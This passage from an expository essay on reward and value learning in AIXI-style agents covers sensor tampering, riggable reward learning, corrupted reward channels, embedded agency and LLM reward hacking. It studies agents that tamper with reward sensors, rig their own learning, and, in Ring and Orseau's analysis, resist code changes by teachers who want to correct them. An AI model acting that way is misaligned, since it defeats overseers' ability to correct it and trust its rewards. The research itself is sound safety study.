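| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | not allowed |

Losing honestly has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The best remaining action is to reach the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter add that some tampering passes the test, such as fixing the sensor at 0 or making it swap 1 and −1. By their definition, however, such tampering passes only in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway. After a loss, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 would show 1 with probability 2/3, but $C$ predicts 1/3, so the swap fails the test.

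### Why the constraint removes the incentive

The proof takes two steps. Take any allowed action, any state $s$ it could lead to and any utility function $u$. By Bayes' rule, observing $r$ multiplies the probability of $u$ by $C(r \mid s,u)$ and divides it by $C(r \mid s)$. The average of the updated probability, over the rewards that the agent might observe, is therefore

$$C(u) \sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\;C(r \mid s,u) = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

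The constraint makes the fraction's numerator and denominator equal, so the fraction is 1. The remaining sum is also 1 because $u$ gives $s$ exactly one value, so $C(r \mid s,u)$ is 1 for one reward and 0 for the rest. This is Armstrong's rule, since the agent's beliefs about the goal after the action are, on average, the same as before it.

Putting this result into the formula for the value of an action gives

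$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent ranks its allowed actions by their effects on the world, as judged by its current beliefs about the goal. The observed reward no longer affects this ranking, so the agent gains nothing by changing the reading on its sensor.

The agent can still learn about its goal from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. Tampering with the reward sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

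An agent that maximized the last formula directly, without a constraint, would never learn if $C$ never changed. If $C$ changed after each reward, the agent would have a different goal at each step, and so a reason to stop itself from learning so that its later selves kept pursuing its present goal. The constrained agent avoids this because it judges actions by its future beliefs.

The theorem depends on which utility functions the agent considers. One such function sets utility equal to whatever the sensor shows. It fits every reward, even one from a tampered sensor, so no evidence can eliminate it, just as no reward could refute the camera hypothesis while the camera was uncovered. If the agent gave this function all the weight, $B$ and $C$ would both predict a 1 from a sensor fixed at 1, and the constraint would let the agent tamper with it. Designers could exclude functions that depend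 on the sensor, but they would have to find the sensor in the agent's model of the world. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest calculating utility instead by adding up the same local score over every small part of the world. A sensor is a small part, so tampering with it could change the total only slightly.

### Twenty states and one step

Everitt and Hutter tested their agent in a world of 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor reported the true reward, one reversed its sign, one always showed −3 and one always showed 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten possible utility functions. The agent could go straight to any state.

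A plain reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor showed 3. The constrained agent began with only its predictions of reward, $B$, and had to work out $C$ from them. To make this possible, the experimenters identified two states in which the sensor was certain to be accurate. $B$ and $C$ must agree in those states, which gives linear equations for the ten unknown probabilities. Each state provides at most seven equations, one for each reward, so at least two states were necessary, and two well-chosen ones were enough. The agent recovered $C$ with high precision and then kept to the allowed actions, which under most settings led only to states with accurate sensors.

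The experiment confirms that the calculation works when somebody can identify honest states. It doesn't show that such an agent would work over a longer period, because it stops after one action and one reward and can't act on what it learns about the goal. Everitt and Hutter's open questions included how to extend the agent to many steps, whether $B$ and $C$ could both be universal priors (as an AIXI-like version would need), and what happens if $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately. Taken literally, the constraint would forbid honest cleaning if $B$ predicted a reward with probability 0.51 and $C$ with 0.50.

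Wyeth and Hutter later showed that a best policy exists for continuous utility functions. Their result applies to a value learner over many steps, because its inner sum is a function of the history. But an agent following the best policy could still manipulate its evidence. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies value learning to practical reinforcement learning to reduce reward hacking.

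### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent that acts many times can influence what it will later learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to choose. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, but only the career the parent names will count.

A child who asks one parent which career to pursue can choose the answer by choosing the parent, if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. They call it "uninfluenceable" if facts about the environment determine the right reward function and the agent only discovers those facts. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always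 agree, because it then makes no difference which parent the child asks.

An agent can accept a guaranteed loss of reward in order to rig its learning. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father would give it 1. But the child would have been better off without this deduction, whether the right career was banking or medicine. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable learning process can lead to such losses if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

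A process that isn't riggable can still go wrong. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its reward function is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent's colour wins. Each function still has a probability of 1/2, so the average reward function is unchanged. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stricter rule from 2015 would forbid this, since the swap changes the reward function that goes with heads.

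Armstrong and colleagues propose to solve this problem by basing the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. They compare it to an instruction in an envelope. If the agent must follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own instruction, but it gains nothing by doing so if it must follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on.

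The test used a grid of 12 squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further away. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The counterfactual learner used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her, and that answer counted as correct for both learners.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | Its correct score | Score of the counterfactual learner |
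|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict. In the second row, it avoids both parents for the same reason Armstrong's earlier agent avoided hearing "cake".

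A drawback of the counterfactual method is that its designers must define in advance what "asking" and "parent" mean. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to choose between an agent that cannot steer its learning and one whose learning they can still correct.

They can also finish the learning before the agent starts to act. Marklund and colleagues mention the common method of fitting a neural network to people's choices and then using it as a fixed reward function. The agent can't rig learning that is already over, but it also can't learn from its teachers that the network is wrong.

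### When the teacher's signal is already wrong

Everitt and Hutter assumed that the observed reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. A household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. That reward is corrupt even if the robot was not looking for a shortcut.

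If any reward may be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each possible true reward function $R$, some pattern of corruption makes the opposite function, $1 - R$, produce the same observations. An agent therefore behaves the same way in both cases. Its true total rewards in the two cases add up to $t$ after $t$ steps, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. Everitt and colleagues proved that any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Without further information, the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking a cake as the reward it gets in the shower.

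Even when only a limited number of states can show a false reward, treating reward as evidence doesn't guarantee a good result. Imagine ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1, where at most two sensors are faulty. A robot that trusts most sensors will settle in the room that shows 1. But that room's true reward might be 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 might really be worth 1. The robot would then lose 0.9 per step forever, as much as an ordinary reward maximizer would. This is a worst case, and a robot that is right to expect few faults will usually do better. But more experience won't help a robot in the worst case, because it sees a room's reward only from inside that room.

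The robot can do better if it learns about each room from other rooms. Everitt and colleagues proved that it can discover the true reward function if, for every state, it has at least one of the following:

- a report from a state that the designers have made safe, such as their own laboratory
- reports from more than $2q$ different states, where $q$ is the greatest possible number of corrupt ones

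With two faulty sensors, five reports about the same room are enough, because at least three of them must be correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides only one report per state, so it meets the second condition only if nothing is corrupt. A robot that can ask somebody in the kitchen about the shower might meet either condition. A robot that learns from stories might too, since stories can describe any situation and are available almost anywhere.

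Without such reports, the agent can protect itself by picking at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does this "quantilising". If one state in 1,000 is corrupt and good states are common, a threshold of about 0.97 leaves at least 32 states to pick from, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. Its average loss is then at most about 0.06 per step. AIXI can't do this without a change to its equation.

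These results apply to faults that depend on where the robot is. They don't cover a teacher who is mistaken about showers, because the robot will hear the same mistake in every room.

### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what people want from what they do, instead of relying on rewards. Everitt and Hutter note that their framework can include this, with people's actions in place of the rewards. But people make mistakes, so the agent has to work out both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it.

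Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The agent sees only the result, $p(R)$. Suppose that somebody takes out the rubbish every evening, apart from a few lapses. All of these explanations fit:

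| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| A clean house | Fairly sensibly, with some human failings |
| A dirty house | In exactly the opposite way, so that sensible steps become self-defeating ones |
| Nothing | Always behaves like this, whatever the goal |
| To perform exactly these actions, lapses included | Perfectly |

More observation doesn't help, because the explanations agree about what the person would do in every possible situation.

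Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as AIXI does with its environment, does not work either. An explanation with the opposite goal needs only two extra minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, so it is almost as simple as the original. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are probably simpler than the one in the first, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation must also state how large each human failing is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

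Armstrong and Mindermann proved the result about opposite goals for any reasonable programming language. Their claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which they support with arguments of this kind. Either way, an agent with a universal prior wouldn't learn what people want just by watching them. It would also need assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Since people manage to understand each other, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions without having learned them from observation.

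The same difficulty applies to rewards, since giving a reward is also a human action. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids it because $C$ assumes that the teacher's reward exactly equals the utility of the state. If the agent also considered teachers who reward the opposite of what they want, every reward would fit both a utility function and its negative.

An agent can misread even a sincere and competent teacher. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses agents that learn a reward function from people's comparisons of single steps. If people prefer a step because of what it leads to, the learned function reproduces the long-term value of each state instead of its reward. For example, a person might prefer a robot that has fetched a mop to one that stands idle, because a clean floor will probably follow. The learned function then rewards the robot for holding a mop, so the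 robot has a reason to keep holding one after the floor is clean. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) finds the same confusion in inverse reinforcement learning, and argues that value learning needs to represent both which outcomes people value and why.

### What the designers have to write down

Everitt and Hutter compare four kinds of agent by how easily people can control them, whether they avoid wireheading, and what their designers have to specify:

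| Agent | Easy to control | Avoids wireheading | What the designers specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer, such as AIXI | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Utility maximizer | No | Yes | A utility function over states of the world |
| Value learner | Depends | Depends | The probability of each utility function, given any observation |
| Value reinforcement learner with the constraint | Yes | Yes | The prior probability of each utility function, $C(u)$ |

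"Nothing" in the first row applies only to the agent's program, since somebody still has to produce the rewards. The third row is marked "depends" because the result varies with the rule for evidence. A rule that can't be influenced, like the counterfactual one, requires a definition of the question and of the person who answers it. A rule based on behaviour requires a theory of human mistakes. If the evidence may be corrupt, the designers also need a safe place to collect it or a limit on how much of it is wrong.

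Everitt and Hutter say that a robust way to specify $C(u)$ is still an open problem, which makes the last row less attractive than it looks. The designers don't have to know which utility function is right, but they have to include it among the candidates, and $C$ has to agree with $B$ wherever the sensor is accurate. Suppose that every function on a cleaning robot's list gives a spotless room a value of 1, and none takes vases into account. The robot breaks a vase while cleaning, and the teacher gives it 0. No function on the list gives a spotless room 0, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero, and the robot could not learn from the 0 that vases matter.

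## What changes when the agent is part of its world?

All of the agents so far, including the value learners, think outside the environment. Apart from one variation that Ring and Orseau considered, nothing in the environment can reach their memory or planning. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison between this kind of agent and a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A real robot's computer would be in the same room as the floor the robot cleans, and a burst pipe could ruin both. Researchers call an agent that is physically part of its environment an embedded agent.

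AIXI is uncomputable, but its hypotheses are all computable programs, so none of them contains a complete AIXI. Computable versions have a similar limitation. AIXItl considers only programs below a certain size, and *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXItl is too big to be one of them. The essay is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for its author and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

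AIXI can still learn a lot about its hardware. A program can describe the robot's arm, its memory chips and the receiver that picks up its rewards, just as it can describe a table. But no program can describe the activity in those chips as AIXI's own remembering and choosing. AIXI's equation makes it plan as if its next action will always be the best reply to the complete history, whatever has happened to the chips. In Rob's example, AIXI could perfectly predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its memory cells and still be sure that damage to the cells would never corrupt its memories.

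AIXI can learn whether a camera or a wire determines the reward it receives, but it can't consider what would happen to its goal if somebody damaged the part of the computer that adds up the rewards.

### Teaching danger by punishment

Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI has never suffered serious damage and is holding an anvil over its own head. Rob thinks AIXI might expect to go on seeing the laboratory after letting go, or even to see better once the anvil had knocked the lens out of the way. It could drop the anvil if it thought it might learn something useful.

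Xia suggests solving this with rewards. People could lower the reward whenever the robot starts to lift an anvil and raise it when the robot backs away from a volcano. They could also hold a magnet to one of its fuses to show it how this slows its arm. AIXI would then avoid danger without having to understand death.

Rob accepts that this can work where a crude rule is enough. A robot looking for a cure for cancer never needs to go near a cliff, so people can punish it whenever it does. But a mountain rescue robot has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement would destroy it.

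His main objection is that the robot would learn what its programmers think is deadly, not what is actually deadly. Suppose that a cleaning fluid slowly corrodes the robot's circuits and nobody has noticed. The teachers reward the robot for its clean floors, so it keeps using the fluid. As with the dirt under the rug, even an AIXI that had worked out the chemistry would expect no punishment, because it would correctly predict that its teachers don't know about the corrosion.

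Punishment is also temporary, unlike death. Suppose the robot has 1,000 cycles left and earns a reward of 0.5 in each. It suspects that something at the bottom of a cliff will give it a reward of 1 per cycle. Its teachers have always punished it near cliffs by withholding its reward for 20 cycles, so it expects to lose 20 cycles of reward if it jumps, whatever is at the bottom.

| What the robot expects if there is nothing at the bottom | Total reward in that case | Probability of finding something above which it jumps |
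|---|---|---|
| 20 cycles without reward, then a normal life | 490 | 2% |
| No reward ever again | 0 | 51% |

Xia proposes a series of growing punishments, from which AIXI would infer that a very large one comes next. Rob replies that the predicted punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and that fear of it might then dominate everything AIXI does. The teachers also couldn't demonstrate such a punishment. The robot earns 0.5 per cycle, so to show it a loss of 500 they would have to withhold its reward for the rest of its life. They would instead have to trick an extremely good predictor into expecting a punishment that was never going to happen.

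AIXI would also learn that it is punished only when someone's hand is near the button. The punishments would stop once it was alone, and it would then have a reason to walk up to the edge to test whether they had.

Xia's last resort is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Rob answers that if this expectation frightens AIXI enough to stop it from testing the belief, AIXI may come to fear harmless activities too. If AIXI does test the belief, the evidence will lead AIXI to abandon it.

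### Death as a blank screen

One specialist on AIXI argues that it does not need a concept of death. For AIXI, the end of all percepts is no different from an endless series of identical ones, such as a black image with a fixed reward, and its hypotheses include programs that print exactly this. Its hypotheses also cover many kinds of damage. If somebody swaps the wires to the robot's arms, for example, AIXI is in an environment where the command for the left arm now moves the right one. No learner, human or artificial, knows what an anvil does without some evidence.

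The specialist is right that AIXI can represent its death well enough to plan around it, because an endless reward of 0 adds the same amount to the total as no reward at all. They still disagree about how probable AIXI would consider such a future. Rob concedes that after the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI might well predict 2 and then zeros forever. But a robot approaching a cliff doesn't experience a countdown like this. Every run of zeros in its past has ended, so a program in which the next run never ends needs an extra rule that nothing in the robot's experience supports.

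This underestimates what AIXI could learn from others. Suppose it has watched ten other robots' camera feeds go black for good as anvils hit the robots. A program with one rule for all cameras would predict the same for AIXI's camera. Rob objects that a person who sees others die concludes that they are mortal too, whereas AIXI doesn't think of itself as one of the robots. But AIXI only needs to learn that its camera is like the others to predict a black image.

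The reward is harder to predict, because AIXI has never received one through a broken receiver. In one program the broken receiver might give 0 forever, and in another it might give random numbers that average 0.5. Both programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, so their probabilities depend on the prior. If doing its task earns only 0.4 per cycle, AIXI will drop the anvil unless it assigns the first program a probability of at least 20%.

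AIXI can therefore learn about death, but it may not do so in time, so the specialist relies on teachers. Like parents, they can give very bad rewards for dangerous experiments, and deceive AIXI if they have to, but they would still need to know what is dangerous. AIXI explores no more than is rational, which might make it easier to bring up than a teenager, although the specialist admits that controlling it for a long time could be very hard.

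### A reward maximizer that can lose its code

Ring and Orseau studied agents that do account for changes to their own programs. In the second half of their paper on the delusion box, the environment stores the agent's code and can read and overwrite it. A separate, infinitely fast computer still runs the code, so the agent is only partly embedded. Each action now has three parts: an ordinary action, a program for the delusion box and a new version of the agent's code.

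They compared a reward maximizer of this kind with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 in every step in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In the case they analysed, the only possible change is that the code turns into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box show 0. A reward maximizer that knows its environment will set the box to show 1 for as long as its own code is running. With $c_0$ for the original code and $c_{t-1}$ for the code that chooses the action in step $t$, this means that

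$$r_t = 1 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; c_{t-1} = c_0$$

The total reward is then the number of steps the agent survives. The two agents maximize the same quantity over the same period, so they behave the same way.

Suppose such a robot has 100 steps left. In each step, the risk that somebody overwrites its code is 1% if it cleans the house and 0.1% if it locks itself in a cupboard. Its reward doesn't depend on the state of the floor. It chooses the cupboard because it can expect about 95 steps of reward there, compared with about 63 from cleaning.

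This argument covers a special case and assumes that the agent already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way. The agent also has to be able to change its reward while still observing the world, because it needs to notice threats in advance.

The agent still receives reward as part of its percept here, but it now sets that reward itself, so the teacher's opinion of the floor no longer influences it. It only needs to learn what might change its code, which could include a teacher who wants to correct it. A reward maximizer that understands its own fragility therefore has a reason to resist repairs. An AIXI that ignores its fragility may instead damage itself, for example by dropping an anvil on its head.

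### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own picture of the world is to let it predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture, $\xi$, to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and calculates the probability of the next percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$ as

$$\xi(e \mid h\,a) = \frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

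In ordinary AIXI, a program's weight depends only on how well it predicted the percepts. In joint AIXI, it also depends on how well the program predicted the actions. A program that predicts every reward correctly can therefore lose weight for mispredicting the agent's actions.

Wyeth and Hutter tested this on about the simplest reward process possible, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the reward is the number it chose. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because a short program for the rule never loses weight. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the complete series of correct rewards shrinks to zero, so its errors add up without limit.

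Part of the trouble comes from the semimeasure loss, the probability lost when programs stop. If joint AIXI redistributes this probability after every step, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also works in environments that involve chance is an open problem.

The proof uses uncomputable sequences chosen to cause as much trouble as possible. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice. The result still shows that Joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that ordinary AIXI has. Reward is an external input for both agents, but an agent that has to explain both its own behaviour and its reward with the same programs may find even a simple reward rule harder to learn.

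### Reflective AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter attribute the problem to AIXI being harder to compute than any environment it considers. Reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed in 2015, removes this difference. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs, including those that consult the oracle themselves. A program with the same oracle can also carry out reflective AIXI's planning, so when two reflective AIXI robots share a house, that house, with both robots in it, is among the environments each one considers.

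Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could approximate reflective AIXI more and more closely. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. However, reflective AIXI's main limitation, which they consider serious, is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own hardware or program.

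Reward reaches reflective AIXI in the percept, as before, but the agent can learn from a wider range of teachers. If a robot's teacher were another AIXI, ordinary AIXI's predictions would not be guaranteed to become accurate, because no computable program describes such a teacher. Reflective AIXI's guarantee covers a teacher as powerful as itself.

### From environments to universes

Reflective AIXI can model agents as capable as itself, but it still treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues combine the larger set of hypotheses with joint prediction. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. They prove that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its percepts and actions become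 accurate. They also construct sets of universes that meet this condition.

The agent's own action is now evidence about its world, including the rewards. Suppose a robot is about to press a lever for the first time, and two universes are equally likely:

| Universe | Chance that the robot presses A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calm* | 90% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *Harsh* | 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

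Lever B gives more reward than lever A in both *Calm* and *Harsh*. An agent that learns nothing from its own choice values A at 0.3 and B at 0.4, so it presses B. The embedded agent presses A. Pressing A would raise the probability it assigns to *Calm* to 90%, so A is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Pressing B would raise the probability it assigns to *Harsh* to 90%, so B is worth 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24.

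This reasoning looks like a mistake, but it helps an agent that meets a copy of itself. Suppose two identical robots each decide whether to share a charger or grab it. If both share, each gets a reward of 0.6, and if both grab, each gets 0.2. If only one grabs, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Grabbing earns more reward whatever the other robot does, so an agent that treats its choice as independent will grab. The embedded agent treats its own decision as evidence of what its copy will decide, so it shares if it thinks the probability of a matching choice is above 71%.

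Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity favours this kind of reasoning. If two robots run the same 1,000-bit program, describing them separately takes 2,000 bits, while describing them together takes little more than 1,000. A universal prior therefore gives similar agents far more weight than it would if it treated them as unrelated. If a robot's teacher were built from the same model, the robot could use what it would do in the teacher's place as evidence of which rewards to expect.

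It can also make wrong beliefs about reward harder to correct. In the lever example, the first reward reveals which universe the robot is in. But a robot might believe that any change in its habits is a sign that it is in a universe where rewards will be low from then on. This belief works like the dogmatic prior, but it requires no outside punishment, because the robot treats its own deviation as evidence of low rewards to come.

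The value of a universe is the discounted total of the rewards in its percepts, so this agent's reward is as external as AIXI's. A universe in which the robot keeps a 1 in front of the camera counts as better than one in which it cleans the floor and earns 0.6. Meulemans and colleagues leave out agents that modify their own policy, or whose environment modifies it for them. Their agent can predict what its twin will do about a charger, but their theory doesn't cover an anvil damaging the agent's computer.

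## What do agents that can be built show?

No computer can run AIXI, but a program can approximate it. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical version and tested it on small games without giving it the rules.

### Learning games from reward

The agent MC-AIXI replaces both halves of AIXI's equation with something that takes less computation. It considers only prediction trees, whereas AIXI considers every program that fits its history. The trees predict the next bit of a percept from a limited number of recent bits, and MC-AIXI gives smaller trees more weight. The trees also predict the reward. In noughts and crosses, each percept has 18 bits for the board and 3 for the reward, and the agent predicts all 21 in the same way. To plan, MC-AIXI simulates between 250 and 25,000 possible futures per move, depending on the game, and concentrates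 on the promising ones.

The agent first made many random moves while it built its model. Veness and colleagues then turned off the random moves and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles.

| Game | Rewards | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Win 2, draw 1, loss −2, illegal move −3 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | Chips won or lost | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |
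| Rock-paper-scissors | Win 1, draw 0, loss −1 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Cheese maze | Cheese 10, hitting a wall −10, other moves −1 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Gold 10, tiger −100, listening −1 | 25,000 | 1.12 |

The opponent in noughts and crosses moved at random. Winning takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 2/3 per cycle, and the agent's average of 0.60 is close to that. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the agent reached the best possible average against its opponent, which is 1/18, or about 0.06.

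Veness and colleagues supplied all of these rewards, taking several of the games from earlier papers, and the numbers contained a lot of information. Nobody told the agent that it could not play on an occupied square, but it learned this from a reward of −3. In Tiger, the experimenters also chose how careful the agent would be when they chose the penalty for opening the wrong door. There is gold (worth 10) behind one of two doors and a tiger (worth −100) behind the other. The agent can listen before it opens a door, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, but about 6.7 if the agent listens twice and hears the same thing both times. If the penalty were only 10, listening once would be enough.

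The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only walls, food and ghosts that were nearby or in a straight line from it. It earned a reward of 10 for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for running into a wall and 50 when a ghost caught it. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. Veness and colleagues remark that it had not yet learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but their list of rewards includes nothing for catching a ghost, so it had little reason to learn this.

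MC-AIXI's main weakness is its narrow set of hypotheses. Veness and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. It also had to explore by making random moves, because calculating the value of exploration as AIXI does would take too much computing power.

### The same goal with different hypotheses

Aslanides and colleagues used the same planning method to compare AIXI with related agents. The agents moved around a 10-by-10 maze of tiles, in which one tile gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle. Each step onto an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and each collision with a wall gave −10. The best plan was to find the rewarding tile and stay there, for an average reward of 75 per cycle. The experimenters specified these rewards and also supplied the lowest and highest possible reward, which the planner needed.

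One experiment compared two versions of AIXI with different sets of hypotheses, averaging the results over 50 runs. One version knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about where the rewarding tile was. The other also had to learn where the walls were, how many rewarding tiles there were and how often they paid. The version that knew less earned more on average, because it had more reason to explore. But in a larger maze, it still settled on a mediocre rewarding tile without discovering a better one.

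Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI here, even though it has a guarantee about eventual performance that AIXI lacks. The planner looked only six steps ahead, so when the agent sampled a hypothesis that put the reward further away, it could not plan a route there. The guarantee is therefore of little use for predicting how an agent with such a short planning horizon will perform.

Another agent used the same kind of model and planner but sought knowledge instead of reward. Like the reward-seeking agent, it could learn where the reward was. It came across the rewarding tile early but ignored it, because its goal did not include reward, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by cycle 440.

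### Rewards from judges and checkers

Developers of large language models use reward in another way. They first train a model to predict text. They then let it write answers, give each answer a score, and adjust the model so that answers with high scores become more likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the basic formula, which is called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbf{E}\bigl[\,r(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\bigr]$$

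Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The gradient of the logarithm gives the direction to change $\theta$ to make the answer more likely, and the reward scales the step.

Suppose a model has a single number $\theta$ and gives answer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% at $\theta = 0$. If the model answers A and receives a reward of 1, a training update with step size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.5 and raises the probability of A to 62%. A reward of 0 would leave $\theta$ unchanged. The reward need not be part of the model's input, whereas AIXI receives a reward as part of every percept and predicts the next one.

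The score can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $s$ such that

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If 73% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model should score A about 1 point higher. The model can then score any number of answers that nobody has read. Nobody writes a formula for a good answer, but the developers still choose the judges, their instructions and the answers the judges compare.

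The score can also come from a program that compares an answer to a known solution, runs tests on code, or checks a proof. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The checker could supply rewards at a scale that no group of human judges could match, but those rewards could not measure whether a theorem was worth proving.

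Tests for code leave more room for error because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments showed how much damage a faulty checker can do.

### Does training make reward the goal?

A model that earns reward by exploiting a checker does not necessarily have reward as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations are usually about the task.

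Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later, the robot learns that the button causes these changes and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it would press the button, because its training has never strengthened a decision to go after it. The robot can also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, which is a bad plan if it cares about putting rubbish in the bin.

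One reply is that training favours whichever agents get the most reward, so it should favour those that seek reward. Turner answers that training equally favours agents that seek anything else that coincides with reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, then training favours robots that seek the bin or red objects as much as those that seek reward.

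Another reply is that some learning methods have been proved to eventually find the behaviour with the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems require a kind of exploration that would soon destroy an agent in the real world. Without it, an agent may never come across the button. For example, if the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button on each attempt at its task, it has about a 0.1% chance of pressing it at least once in a million attempts. If it never does, the policy gradient never directly strengthens button-pressing, however large the reward would have been. AIXI doesn't have to press the button by accident first, because it can predict the reward from a button it has never pressed.

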